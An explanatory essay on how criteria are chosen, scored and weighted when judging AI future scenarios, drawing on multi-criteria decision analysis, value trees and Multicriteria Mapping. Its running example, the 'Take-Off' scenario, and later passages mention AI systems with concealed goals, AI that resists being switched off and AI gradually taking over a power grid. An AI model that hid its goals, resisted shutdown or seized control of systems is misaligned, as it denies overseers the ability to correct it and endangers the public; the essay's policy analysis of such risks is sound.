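# Letting participants choose the criteria by which AI future scenarios are judged

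## Scenarios, criteria and the question of who picks them

A scenario describes one way the future could unfold, as an aid to thinking rather than a prediction. Governments, companies and researchers have written many scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI), and readers eventually ask which of these futures would be better. The answer depends on the criterion they use. Suppose two readers, Nadia and Owen, have both read "Take-Off", one of five futures in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). In this future, the leading AI systems outperform human experts at virtually all mental work from 2029 onwards, and the economy grows strongly. The AI systems also have concealed goals and significant control over critical systems. Nadia, who judges futures by national income, thinks this one is good, while Owen, who judges them by whether people stay in control of AI, ranks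 it near the bottom. Both have understood the scenario correctly, so rereading it would not settle their disagreement.

### The basic terms

People judge scenarios by different criteria, which are values or objectives such as income, health, freedom or safety from disaster. A criterion is easily confused with a descriptor, a feature that distinguishes one scenario from another, such as the speed of AI progress. Describing a scenario this way doesn't settle whether more of the feature is good. The Government Office for Science rates its scenarios on six such features. A high rating for labour displacement means only that machines have taken over a lot of work, which a reader may welcome or dread. The rating for security is less neutral, because its upper end stands for AI that acts as intended and stays under human control, and hardly anyone will read that as a neutral description.

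A score measures how well a scenario does on one criterion. A weight is how much that criterion counts relative to the others, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose Nadia and Owen both give Take-Off 90 out of 100 for income and 10 for human control, and a slower, safer future 40 and 80. If Nadia puts 0.8 of her weight on income and Owen puts 0.8 of his on control, she ranks Take-Off first and he ranks it second, even though they agree on every score.

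Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods for judging options on several criteria and combining the results by stated rules, usually by multiplying each score by its criterion's weight and adding up the results. Analysts who follow the UK government's *Use of MCDA in options appraisal of economic cases* score each option against the criteria, check the scores with stakeholders, and assign weights to get a ranked list. They then run a sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs to see whether the ranking changes. Scores and weights can come from experts or stakeholders, according to an introduction to the method from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. Either group can also choose the criteria, before any scoring begins.

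In participatory foresight, people from outside the expert team help study possible futures, but how much they get to decide varies a great deal. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, reviewed 59 computer science papers that used scenarios to explore new technologies. Of these, 21 dealt mainly with AI, all but one of them from 2022 or later. They describe participation using a borrowed four-level scale, on which organisers consult people, include them, collaborate with them or let them own the process. A participant can sit quite high on that scale by writing and arguing about scenarios without having any say in the criteria used to judge them.

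### Three questions that exercises mix

Asking people about a scenario can mean asking how likely it is, how good it would be, or how well some policy would do in it, and these three questions are easy to confuse.

When asked to judge scenarios, audiences most readily think of likelihood. In 2026, a team from the University of Vaasa asked a conference audience which of several scenarios for AI and democracy seemed most likely, and the majority chose one in which AI weakens and narrows democracy. Their answer should not be read as a preference, since participants also spoke of democracy as worth keeping for its own sake. Scenario planners disagree about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. *Extending the combined use of Scenarios and Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (Ram, 2012) reports the main objection, which is that scenarios are incomplete descriptions and a set of them does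 not divide up the possibilities as probabilities require. The British government's AI scenarios can overlap or turn into one another, and they do not address likelihood.

There is fair evidence that people can judge how likely something is separately from how good it would be. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,100 people in Germany. Each person saw a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next decade and rated, among other things, whether each would happen and whether it was positive or negative. Across the average ratings of the 71 statements, the correlation between the two was 0.054, which is close to zero. "AI is misused by criminals" ranked second for likelihood and last for desirability. Scenarios are much more detailed than one-line statements, though, and people may find it harder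 to judge a vivid story dispassionately when it seems bound to happen.

The same survey also found that perceived risk and perceived benefit together accounted for about 96% of the variation in how positively people rated the statements. But the researchers supplied both criteria, and both are very broad. Owen's fear of losing control of the machines counts as a risk, and so does a translator's fear of losing her job. The figure shows that people's overall ratings follow their sense of risk and benefit, but not which values they have in mind when they judge them.

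Planning workshops usually focus on how well a policy would do. In July 2026 the non-profit Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust brought 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations to Washington. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes how they worked through a "Slow" and a "Fast" version of 2030, looking for steps worth taking now that would hold up in either. Participants started from a prepared list of recommendations, changed and added to it, and voted. They also disagreed sharply about how likely each scenario was. Deciding whether a policy holds up also requires a standard. Partnership on AI has long worked towards broadly shared prosperity, but a group that cared most about national security might have voted for other policies in the same two futures.

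People use criteria of value to judge how good a scenario is, and these criteria have no bearing on how likely it is. They also matter to the policy question, wherever somebody has to say what would count as success.

Scenario work surprisingly often leaves out the question of whether a future would be good. A classification that Barnett and colleagues cite sorts scenarios by whether they explore what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a specific target. None of these categories covers whether the future would be good, and the third assumes that somebody has already picked the target. The European Commission's foresight unit makes a similar complaint in EU Policy Lab's *The futures we build* (2026), that traditional scenarios tend to take a society's values as given.

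### How much the organisers hand over

At one end of the range, experts fix everything, and Nadia and Owen read the result. A modest step away from this is for experts to choose the criteria and let participants set the weights. Owen can then say that control matters most to him, provided that control is on the list. Participants can remove a criterion by giving it a weight of zero, but they cannot add one that the experts left out.

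Organisers can also offer a menu of criteria for participants to pick from. A long menu reminds people of things they would not have thought of, but it also steers them towards the organisers' wording. Organisers can give participants more freedom by letting them write their own criteria, as in Multicriteria Mapping, an interview method in which each person defines, scores and weights them. The remaining design is a compromise in which everybody scores a required core of criteria and can add their own. Under this design, Nadia has to score Take-Off for human control even if she would never have raised the subject, though she can give that criterion almost no weight if the rules allow it.

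None of these designs settles who writes the scenarios. In the German survey, the researchers drew up the 71 statements from earlier studies and expert workshops, so experts had a large say in what respondents could judge.

### Where the methods come from

The advice to begin with values owes most to the decision analyst Ralph Keeney and his 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking*. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in *MIT Sloan Management Review*, he wrote that people facing a decision usually list their alternatives first and only then look for criteria to tell them apart. He thought this was backward and that people should start with their values, which he defined as "principles for evaluating the desirability of any possible alternatives or consequences". In his example, people who drafted alternative air pollution standards had usually looked at parts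 per million of various pollutants. If they had asked the people affected what they cared about, they would have heard about health, visibility and jobs.

Scenario planning developed separately, out of military and policy work in the 1950s, and for a long time its users judged strategies by intuition. *Scenarios and Decision Analysis* (Wright and Cairns, 2011) describes its authors' own informal method as ticks and crosses. *Enhancing Strategy Evaluation in Scenario Planning* (Goodwin and Wright, 2001) warned that informal evaluation could lead people to select inferior strategies, and proposed decision analysis as the remedy. *Integrating Multicriteria Decision Analysis and Scenario Planning* (Stewart, French and Rios, 2013) describes a later form of the procedure, in which the decision-maker settles on one set of criteria and weights, calculates a total for every strategy in every scenario,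 and chooses from the resulting table.

That procedure assumes the weights stay the same whatever future arrives. Montibeller, Gummer and Tumidei (2006) found this awkward in practice and ran a separate analysis inside each scenario, with weights that could differ. Stewart and colleagues give a plausible reason to let them differ, which is that a politician may trade equity against conservation differently in a boom, when voters will put up with costly conservation, than in a recession. The same reasoning applies to AI. Nadia gave income a heavy weight while living in today's economy. In a future as rich as Take-Off, she might care less about further growth and more about who is in charge.

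Adding up scores across criteria can also hide information that a value depends on. Stewart and colleagues show this with a small example, which is easiest to follow if each of its two criteria stands for the interests of a different group. Strategy A fails both groups in the first scenario and satisfies both in the second. Strategy B satisfies one group in the first scenario and the other group in the second. With equal weights, A's totals are 0 and 1, and B's are ½ and ½. A cautious person will prefer B for its steady total. Someone who wants the groups to fare alike will prefer A, but the totals don't show how each group fared.

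Their remedy is to weigh each pairing of a criterion with a scenario separately, which gets laborious. They conjecture that people can manage about 30 to 50 pairings, so five scenarios would allow six to ten criteria. If twenty participants each wrote their own criteria, the pooled list could pass that limit in a few minutes.

This literature is limited as a guide to comparing AI futures because it mostly evaluates strategies by how well they hold up under each scenario. People have also compared scenarios directly, but often without stated criteria. Leading South Africans did so at a workshop in 1991 and 1992, where the futures were named "ostrich", "lame duck", "Icarus" and "flight of the flamingos", names that already indicated which one was best. According to Stewart and colleagues, the participants embraced the flamingos as self-evidently the only desirable future, without any analytical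 comparison of policies.

The political argument for letting participants choose the criteria came from participatory technology assessment. From 1972 to 1995 the US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, whose experts studied the likely effects of new technologies. Sclove (2010), in *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, praised the rigour of its reports but objected that they gave a misleading impression of objectivity. In an essay of the same title in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he listed the norms that the office routinely applied, including efficiency, economic growth, health and safety, and national security. He asked why it did not just as routinely consider work satisfaction, parenting, race relations or the power of corporations over their workers. He accepted the use of values but objected that the office neither explained nor defended its selection.

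In the late 1980s the Danish Board of Technology began to hold consensus conferences, in which about 15 laypeople read up on a technology, heard from experts and interest groups, and presented their findings in the parliament building. Some of the conferences influenced legislation, including limits on genetic screening in hiring. But a lay panel that writes a report does not score anything, and its criteria may stay as implicit as the experts'.

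### What is in dispute

Advocates of letting participants choose the criteria expect it to improve relevance and legitimacy. In Keeney's pollution example, which supports the claim about relevance, outsiders name things that specialists have stopped noticing. On legitimacy, Sclove argues that citizens have a democratic right to take part in decisions about technology. He adds that laypeople tend to excel at value judgements because they can voice them without risking their professional standing. He is cautious about how much a small panel can represent, and calls its judgement illuminating but not definitive.

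People who want to fix the criteria in advance expect this to provide coverage and comparability. They worry that participants left to choose will miss criteria that don't readily come to mind without prompting. Even firms often use too few criteria when they weigh up strategies, according to earlier research cited by Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008). The worry is greatest for catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm to a whole society or to humanity, including irreversible harm. Films may bring this risk to mind, but *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) points out that fiction favours AI with a body, such as a robot or an android, and may distract people from kinds that are harder to picture. For example, a viewer might think of a robot army but not of software that gradually takes over the running of a power grid.

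A prepared list of criteria also has gaps. The Office of Technology Assessment had expert staff and a review process, but according to Sclove it generally did not consider how a technology might affect the structure of democracy.

Fixed criteria seem better for comparing results. If everybody scores the same list, organisers can average the scores, compare groups and repeat the exercise next year. If two participants each write their own criteria, their totals measure different things even if both are 70. But people who answer the same question may still judge it on different grounds. *Conditional Values* (2026), a cross-national study of whether people think AI is good or bad for humanity, finds that favourable verdicts in different countries can come from different mixes of attitudes to progress, resources, institutions, authority and openness.

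How an organiser should treat a missing criterion depends on why the participant left it out. Suppose Nadia writes her own list and leaves out human control. She may have thought about control and not care much about it, in which case an organiser who adds it is overriding her. But if it never occurred to her, an organiser who leaves it out is recording a judgement she might change as soon as somebody mentioned it.

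## How experts set the criteria in advance

If experts put human control on the list before Nadia arrives, it no longer matters whether she would have thought of it. The experts then have to decide what else to include, and analysts in government and research have a fairly settled routine for this.

### From a long list to a short one

Experts usually begin with what others have published. *Decision support for energy system transformation* (Mesa Estrada, Haase and colleagues, 2026) sets criteria for judging how well 25 free computer programs for multi-criteria analysis serve researchers who assess sustainability. The team found 112 journal articles that used such software, noted the reasons given for choosing it, matched these against the methodological literature, and then dropped some criteria and added others. They ended up with 29 criteria and defined what would count as weak, moderate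 or strong on each. They considered users' needs but learned of them through published articles, so users who had published nothing had little chance to influence the list.

Experts are the other common source of criteria. *Renewable Energy Problems*, a review of decision methods, covers three ways of selecting criteria: literature review, expert consultation and the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. For a workshop, *Multi-criteria analysis* (Dodgson, Spackman and colleagues, 2009), a manual for British officials, suggests brainstorming what would distinguish a good choice from a bad one. If an interest group isn't in the room, the team can invite it, study its policy statements or have a colleague play its part, which could mean a civil servant speaking for a trade union.

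Much of the choice of criteria may happen before the criteria workshop. Analysts who follow the British government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) derive their criteria from "critical success factors", which the project team has already settled. Someone who joins at the workshop can refine those factors but has less opportunity to question them.

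The team then shortens the list. Dodgson and colleagues say a typical list has six to twenty criteria, though choosing a site for nuclear waste may take more than a hundred. ACT Treasury's *Multi-Criteria Analysis approach*, which applies to projects in the Australian Capital Territory, limits the list to between five and ten.

Each criterion needs an indicator that people can measure or judge, and a rule for converting that indicator into a score. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) uses a crisis response service as its running example. One indicator is the number of calls the service can handle per hour. Going from 80 to 100 calls adds 50 points on a scale of 0 to 100, while going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10, because further improvements matter less. Specialists estimate the number of calls from evidence, and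 "decision stakeholders" chosen by the organisers judge how much each improvement is worth.

When a criterion has no natural measure, stakeholders can score the best option 100, the worst 0, and the rest in between. This is quick, but it mixes up how well an option performs with how much the scorers like it. A score of 0 also means only that the option is the worst in the current set.

When analysts set weights, they have to consider how much the options differ on a criterion as well as how important it is in general. A family buying a car may care most about safety, but if every car on its list is about equally safe, safety should get a low weight. Likewise, catastrophic risk would get a low weight if the AI scenarios were all about equally dangerous, however much the participants feared it.

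### The tests a list should pass

A good list of criteria is complete, free of duplicates, measurable and understandable. Completeness is the hardest to check because there is no full list to compare against. Dodgson and colleagues advise teams to group their criteria under headings and ask whether a whole category is missing. They also suggest a check for when one option scores at least as well as another on every criterion and better on some. Before discarding the weaker option, the team should ask whether it has some advantage that the criteria miss.

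Removing unnecessary criteria can be risky where rare harms are concerned. A team may drop a criterion if all the options would score the same on it, since it cannot affect the ranking, but Dodgson and colleagues urge caution because an option added later may score differently. For example, a team comparing five AI futures, none of which includes an engineered pandemic, could reasonably drop pandemics from its list. It would then have no criterion for pandemics if somebody proposed a sixth future that included one.

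Two criteria can be closely related and still need separate places on the list. Dodgson and colleagues describe a drug company that judges new compounds by their commercial value and by how far they meet an unmet medical need, which tend to rise together. To test whether medical need is a separate value, Dodgson and colleagues ask which of two compounds the company would prefer if both earned the same and one met a greater need. The same test works for AI futures. If two futures have the same national income and Nadia prefers the one in which more people have jobs, then work matters to her for reasons other than income and should be listed separately.

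The 2024 guidance is stricter, and probably too strict when the criteria are values. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* advises analysts to avoid pairs of criteria in which performance on one directly influences performance on the other. Faster AI progress may well cause job losses, so an analyst who applied this rule literally could drop job losses from the list, even though they are what many people care about.

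Adding up weighted scores requires a different kind of independence, in which people can score an option on one criterion without knowing its scores on the others. Dodgson and colleagues illustrate this with a trifle, since how much someone enjoys it depends on the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge, not just the amount of each. Nobody can sensibly score an AI system's capability alone, because whether high capability is welcome or alarming depends on whether people can control the system. A team can either merge capability and control into a single criterion or reject options below a minimum level of control before scoring the rest.

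A measurable criterion must be specific enough to score, and "environmental impact" is usually too vague. ACT Treasury also wants stakeholders to interpret each criterion consistently. Without a shared definition, one person scoring "security" may be thinking of hackers and another of AI that resists being switched off.

The people who write the list of criteria mostly also decide whether it is good enough. Dodgson and colleagues envisage a small team of officials doing this, and accept that judgements about double counting depend on the organisation's values. The 2024 guidance also requires the team to check its list with experts and stakeholders before scoring. The Government Analysis Function adds an independent reviewer, who must come from outside the programme but may well share the programme's values.

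### The British AI scenarios

The Government Office for Science developed its AI scenarios in a similar way, but looked for uncertainties rather than values. It prepared its first set for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, drawing on more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes how desk research and workshops produced 27 uncertainties, which the team grouped into five: capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics. Each of the five had two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The team checked the outcomes against one another and discarded combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. The experts then voted, which helped the team choose five that were diverse and interesting enough.

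None of this involved deciding which future was good. The office deliberately left out largely benign futures because it wanted to test policies under difficult conditions. That suits policy testing, but anyone who uses the five scenarios to find out what people want is asking them to choose only among troubled futures.

The research company Thinks then presented the scenarios to members of the public, in a smaller and quicker study than the office would have liked. Participants agreed that safety mattered more than other factors such as capability, and they found risks easier to imagine than opportunities. Experts had already built the scenarios, so participants had no part in choosing the five uncertainties.

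For the 2026 set, the Government Office for Science kept most of this framework. After comments from peer reviewers, it separated labour displacement from adoption to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what it does to their jobs. It rated each scenario from 1 to 5 on the resulting six uncertainties. The office does not calculate the sums in the last two columns of the table.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation | Sum | Sum with displacement reversed |
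|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 17 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 22 | 24 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 18 | 16 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 18 | 14 |

The office shows each scenario's ratings on a six-spoke radar chart, where higher ratings produce a larger shaded shape. The ratings describe the scenarios without judging them, but a large shape looks like a good result, and the office's written descriptions of the charts encourage that reading. In the Slow Burn scenario, relatively few people lose their jobs, yet the office describes its performance as "weak in Capability, Adoption and especially Displacement".

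Readers who treat the chart as a report card may add up the ratings, which Dodgson and colleagues describe as a common mistake. In the resulting totals, Take-Off, in which AI systems with concealed goals control critical systems, ties for second place, and Slow Burn comes last. If a reader counts displacement as bad and reverses its scale, so that 5 becomes 1, Slow Burn rises to second and Take-Off drops to last. Even a reader who makes this correction is still assuming that more capability and more adoption are good, and that all six uncertainties matter equally.

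The scales work poorly as marks out of five for two other reasons. Their ends are relative, so a 5 for security still leaves room for some malicious use, and a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than today's. Security also covers both malicious use and AI that evades human control, so readers can't tell from a single number which is the problem.

A policy team has to add its own criteria, scores and weights before it can call one of these futures better. The Government Office for Science leaves this to its readers, inviting them to consider which scenario is "best" for the UK or for the objective they are responsible for. A Treasury official and a Home Office official would have different objectives and could defend different answers. They might also need criteria that the six uncertainties do not directly cover, such as job quality, loneliness and inequality, which the office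 mentions.

The Department of Health and Social Care came much closer to setting criteria. It examined what the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios would each mean for the health system, the care system, patient experience, the workforce and equity. The department tested its versions of the scenarios in interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and others, but it does not list patients among them, even though patient experience was one of the areas it examined. The published summary contains no scores or weights, so it doesn't establish which future would be best for health.

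### The Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, developed a set of scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025 and published it as *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*. Its staff listed 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI, then cut them to nine that were as causally independent of one another as possible. They turned each parameter into a yes-or-no question, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. From the 512 possible combinations of answers, the staff discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They grouped the rest and revised the results with a panel of 20 experts that excluded anyone directly affiliated with industry.

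The work produced five scenarios with several possible endings: The Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. A chart in CFG's collected scenarios places them by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. Both axes are descriptors, as in the British set, but some endings have names that influence readers' judgment, such as "Licensed Utopia" and "Silicon Blackmail", much as the South African flamingos did.

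One of CFG's cuts shows how choosing descriptors differs from choosing criteria. CFG defined job loss as a rise of at least five percentage points in US unemployment due to AI, and left it out because job loss depends largely on how autonomous AI systems are. This makes sense when the aim is to tell scenarios apart, since a consequence adds little once its cause is on the list, but it would be a bad reason to leave job loss out when judging them. Most people care whether AI can automate research because of the consequences, including those for their jobs.

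CFG kept large-scale misuse, setting the threshold at more than a million deaths, $100 billion in economic damage or a change of over 3% in election outcomes. It also kept alignment (whether AI systems reliably share their developers' goals) because it considers misaligned advanced AI an existential danger. Its list therefore covers disasters well but includes little about everyday life. CFG acknowledges deliberately leaving out much of the day-to-day disruption.

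In the pruning, CFG also left out a hopeful future in which powerful open-weight models (AI systems whose trained parameters anyone can download) spread without large-scale misuse. It thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers planning ahead, though it did not consider the hopeful future unlikely. A participant who valued open access to technology would not find the future that best supports her view, even if she could write all the criteria herself.

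### The case for fixed criteria

A fixed list is attractive mainly because everybody uses the same criteria. The health department could compare three very different futures because it examined the same things in each. But a list makes results comparable only among the people who adopt it. Kugemann and Polatidis, in *Methodological Framework to Select Evaluation Criteria for Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, observe that studies of road fuels and vehicles use a wide variety of criteria and seem to have no consistent way of choosing them, which makes their results hard to compare. Letting each expert write a separate list therefore creates the same difficulty as letting each participant write one.

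The two sets of AI scenarios differ over jobs but agree on much else, including alignment, misuse, open models and international cooperation. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because CFG's staff knew the first British set, and two people advised on both CFG's scenarios and the second British set.

Fixed lists can also remind people to consider rare harms. Dodgson and colleagues cite research showing that recent or memorable experiences unduly influence people's judgement, and they see a structured list as a partial remedy. CFG's list supports their view, since misuse and alignment stay on it whether or not they are in the news. Still, listing a harm guarantees only that somebody will score it. In the first British set, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" has 4 out of 5 for safety. The rating alone doesn't show that one of the scenario's AI systems may be so general that nobody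 can evaluate it across all its uses.

A third advantage is that other people can repeat the exercise. The Government Analysis Function warns that people's direct ratings of how strongly they prefer something have limited repeatability, and a list that changed each time would add another source of variation. Official lists change too, though. Between its two sets, the Government Office for Science renamed "safety" as "security", saying the new title was clearer. In the first set, the safe end of the scale included AI aligned with widely accepted social values, and the unsafe end included biased decisions. The new scale's ends include neither, but they do include malicious use, which the office had previously grouped under level of use. A 4 for safety in the first set and a 4 for security in the second therefore measure different things.

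The change of name also illustrates the usual objection to fixed criteria, that the values of the people who wrote the list shape it without being disclosed. Few readers of the 2026 charts will notice that the scale no longer includes bias. Sclove objected to the Office of Technology Assessment on these grounds, and researchers have made similar complaints about expert appraisals of geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Values can also enter through the selection rule. CFG counted a parameter as significant if it would alter strategic decisions, for example by redirecting billions in investment or reshaping international agreements. A parameter that mattered a great deal to ordinary people could fail that test if it would not change the decisions of a government or a large investor.

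Defenders of fixed criteria can reply that a published list is at least open to challenge. Dodgson and colleagues count this among the advantages of multi-criteria analysis over informal judgement, because people can examine the criteria and change them if they seem inappropriate. The reply has some force, since CFG published its reason for leaving out job loss and anyone can dispute it. Critics have much less to dispute when a person judges by unstated standards.

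How much a challenge achieves depends on who makes it and when. The peer reviewers of the second British set influenced its list of uncertainties because the office consulted them before finishing the set. Workshop participants usually see the list later, after the organisers have built their scoring sheets around it. Free software offers limited help to organisers who want to let participants rework the list, since Mesa Estrada and colleagues found the programs they tested weak at involving stakeholders and structuring the problem.

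## How participants choose, score and weight their own criteria

Organisers who want participants to write the criteria have to involve them before preparing scoring sheets. They can interview people about their values and arrange the answers in a diagram called a value tree. In Multicriteria Mapping, a participant starts with an empty list of criteria and produces a ranking in a single interview. Deliberative Mapping spreads similar work over months, and citizens agree on their criteria as a group.

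### Value trees

Keeney thought people should start with their values, but most people list a mixture of things when asked about them. Owen might list "human control", "no disasters", "an off switch" and "democracy" together. *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) lists four questions, from a textbook by Clemen and Reilly, that help an interviewer sort such answers. The interviewer asks why something is important, how to achieve it, what the person means by it, and what more general objective it belongs to.

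Asking why a criterion matters leads from means to ends. If Owen wants an off switch so that people can stop a dangerous system, the switch is a means, and he would have no use for it in a future where no system needed stopping. Asking how to achieve an end leads back to means, for example from control to off switches, licences and inspections. The remaining questions sort the ends into broader and narrower ones. When Owen explains what he means by control, he may divide it into governments' control over AI companies and people's control over the systems they use. He may also decide that control is one aspect of self-government, along with free elections.

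The interviewer then draws the ends as a tree, with general values at the top and specific ones below, and keeps the means in a separate diagram. Only the ends should receive scores. JPT's *Asset Management*, an article for petroleum engineers, gives the example of a company that wants fewer pipeline accidents because they kill people and damage the environment. If the company scored accidents as well as deaths and environmental damage, it would count the same harm twice.

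The same objective can be a means for one person and an end for another. An interviewer could ask Owen to imagine an AI system that runs the country wisely and never harms anyone. If he has no objection, he wanted control only as protection against disaster, and avoiding disaster should be the criterion. If he objects, control is an end for him and belongs on the tree as a separate criterion.

The interviewer also has to know when to stop asking why. According to *Value-Focused Thinking*, a chapter-by-chapter summary of Keeney's book, an objective that is an end in one decision can be a means in another. If the interviewer keeps asking, nearly every answer becomes "a good life", which is too vague to distinguish between two AI futures.

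West German researchers used value trees in the 1980s to find out how different parts of society judged energy systems. *Structuring West Germany's energy objectives* (Keeney, Renn and von Winterfeldt, 1987) describes interviews with leading representatives of nine organisations, including the Catholic and Lutheran churches, the trade union federation, an industry association and a nature society. The researchers drew a separate tree for each organisation and then merged the nine into one. They wanted to use the criteria to judge futures as well as technologies. The longer German study, *Sozialverträglichkeit von Energieversorgungssystemen* (Keeney, Renn and colleagues), discusses using the criteria to identify more and less desirable energy scenarios. That makes their work a closer precedent for judging AI scenarios than most multi-criteria analysis, which compares policies.

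Merging trees is easier than merging rankings because a tree shows what people care about but not how much. A union and an employers' association can both accept a tree that includes wages and profits, and then weight the two very differently. The merged tree gives everybody the same criteria, as an expert list does, but the criteria come from the groups themselves. A careless analyst may still obscure what the groups meant by putting an industrialist's concern for reliable electricity and a conservationist's concern for safe reactors under one heading.

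Keeney, Renn and von Winterfeldt call their merged list comprehensive and politically legitimate, but its legitimacy depends on how well the leaders of nine organisations represented everybody else. In *Structuring Objectives for Problems of Public Interest*, Keeney applied a similar procedure to the transport of spent nuclear fuel, again drawing on organised interests: the nuclear industry, state governments, and environmental and public interest groups. In *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel went beyond organised interests and held two "public value forums" with selected members of the West German public, partly to see whether laypeople could state their values in this way.

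An organiser who applied the nine-organisation design to AI might invite technology companies, unions, churches and consumer groups. Nobody would then speak for future generations or for people who distrust all of these groups.

### Multicriteria Mapping

Andy Stirling of the University of Sussex developed Multicriteria Mapping with collaborators. The method keeps each participant's criteria separate, so nobody has to accept a merged list. *Multicriteria Mapping Manual*, version 4.0 (Coburn, Stirling and Bone, 2025), describes the procedure in detail.

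Before any interviews, the organisers choose a "focal goal", a broad aim that people with different views can accept, such as managing a city's waste more sustainably. They also choose the core options that every participant must score, ideally no more than six if the participants aren't specialists. Participants can add options of their own. Coburn and colleagues call the core options a necessary compromise on their principle that the participant should be "in the driving seat", since results would be hard to compare if everybody scored different options.

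The software lets organisers enter some criteria in advance, but Coburn and colleagues generally advise against it because a ready-made list may bias people, and they consider such a list unnecessary for rigorous comparison. If Nadia and Owen rank the same five futures, an organiser can compare their rankings even though their criteria differ. To compare their scores, though, an analyst has to decide which of their criteria are similar enough to group together, which gives the analyst some influence over the results.

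Coburn and colleagues allow 10 to 20 minutes each for introductions, options, criteria, weights and winding up, and 60 to 90 minutes for scoring. The total is 110 to 190 minutes. They tell interviewers to expect two hours and allow no more than three, so an interview in which every step takes its maximum time would have to be cut short.

#### Defining the criteria

The interviewer asks what would make the options better or worse at meeting the focal goal. If the participant gets stuck, the interviewer returns to the participant's earlier remarks, and offers examples only as a last resort, keeping them as general as "public health" or "cost". The 2025 version also suggests showing a very diverse set of examples in thought bubbles, which the first version, Stirling and Coburn's *Multicriteria Mapping Manual* (2014), did not include. Like any list of suggested criteria, these examples can influence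 what participants choose as well as jog their memory.

As on an expert list, the criteria should be specific and should not overlap, so somebody who lists "cost to industry" should leave industry out of "cost to wider society". Coburn and colleagues suggest starting with three or four criteria (the 2014 version suggested four to six) and adding more during the interview. They put the practical limit at about twelve, beyond which scoring becomes exhausting. A participant with nine options and twelve criteria would have to give 216 scores, because the method asks for two scores for each option under each criterion. Even with 90 minutes for scoring, the participant would have 25 seconds per score.

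#### Scoring

The participant gives every option a pessimistic and an optimistic score on each criterion, and the interviewer notes the reasons. The gap between the two scores can reflect missing information, circumstances that vary, or an assumption that could reasonably go either way. For human control, Nadia might give the Take-Off scenario a score of 30 if the AI systems' concealed goals turn out to be fairly harmless, and 0 if they don't.

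The range need not include the most extreme outcomes. If participants ask how pessimistic to be, the interviewer tells them to cover what they consider reasonably likely. The scores could therefore omit a catastrophic risk. Suppose Nadia thinks a future has a one in a hundred chance of ending in disaster. She may leave the disaster out of her pessimistic score for "safety" because it is unlikely, and it would then not affect her ranking, however much weight she gives safety. She can avoid this by making "chance of catastrophe" a criterion and scoring how large that chance is.

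The two versions of the manual also differ on what a score means. Stirling and Coburn wrote that on a scale starting at zero, an option scoring 8 performs twice as well as one scoring 4. Coburn and colleagues now say that only the differences between scores are meaningful. An improvement from 40 to 60 is worth as much as one from 60 to 80, but 80 is not twice as good as 40, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

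Scores for AI scenarios will usually have weaker support than scores for policies such as recycling schemes, which participants can judge using evidence from places that have tried them. Participants scoring Take-Off have mainly the written description, and have to guess what it leaves out.

#### Weighting and checking the result

Coburn and colleagues recommend a short break before weighting, because participants then have to think more about their values than about evidence. They can give the least important criterion a weight of 10 and work upwards, or give a reference criterion such as cost a weight of 50 and weight the others relative to it. The software then combines the scores and weights into a range for each option.

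In this invented example, Nadia compares two futures on two criteria, income and human control. The last two columns show her totals if she gives income a weight of 0.8 or 0.6, with the rest going to human control.

| Future | Income | Human control | Total with 0.8 on income | Total with 0.6 on income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-Off | 70–100 | 0–30 | 56–86 | 42–72 |
| Slower, safer future | 0–40 | 60–100 | 12–52 | 24–64 |

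With a weight of 0.8 on income, Take-Off scores higher even if it turns out badly and the slower future turns out well. With a weight of 0.6, the ranges overlap, and the ranking depends on which assumptions hold. The ends of the ranges may be too extreme, because each assumes that everything goes well or everything goes badly. If Take-Off produces the most income when people hand most decisions to machines, it can't get its optimistic scores for both income and control, and its top total of 86 is too high.

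The interviewer finally shows the participant the ranking and asks whether anything in it is surprising. The participant can change the weights freely, but changing the scores requires a concrete reason, such as a forgotten issue, and not just dislike of the ranking. Interviewers who suspect that somebody is adjusting scores to get a particular result should still allow it, but ask for reasons and write down their suspicion afterwards. The interview ends when the participant is satisfied that the ranking expresses their view.

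#### Refusing to trade

Adding up weighted scores lets enough of one good thing make up for the loss of another. Owen may think that no amount of income could make up for humanity losing control of AI. If so, he can enter control as a "principle" and mark each future as acceptable or unacceptable under it, without scores or weights. Any future that fails even one principle drops out of his ranking. He can also use a principle as a threshold, so that he rules out futures below some minimum level of control and trades control against income above it. If he has several principles, he puts them in order of priority.

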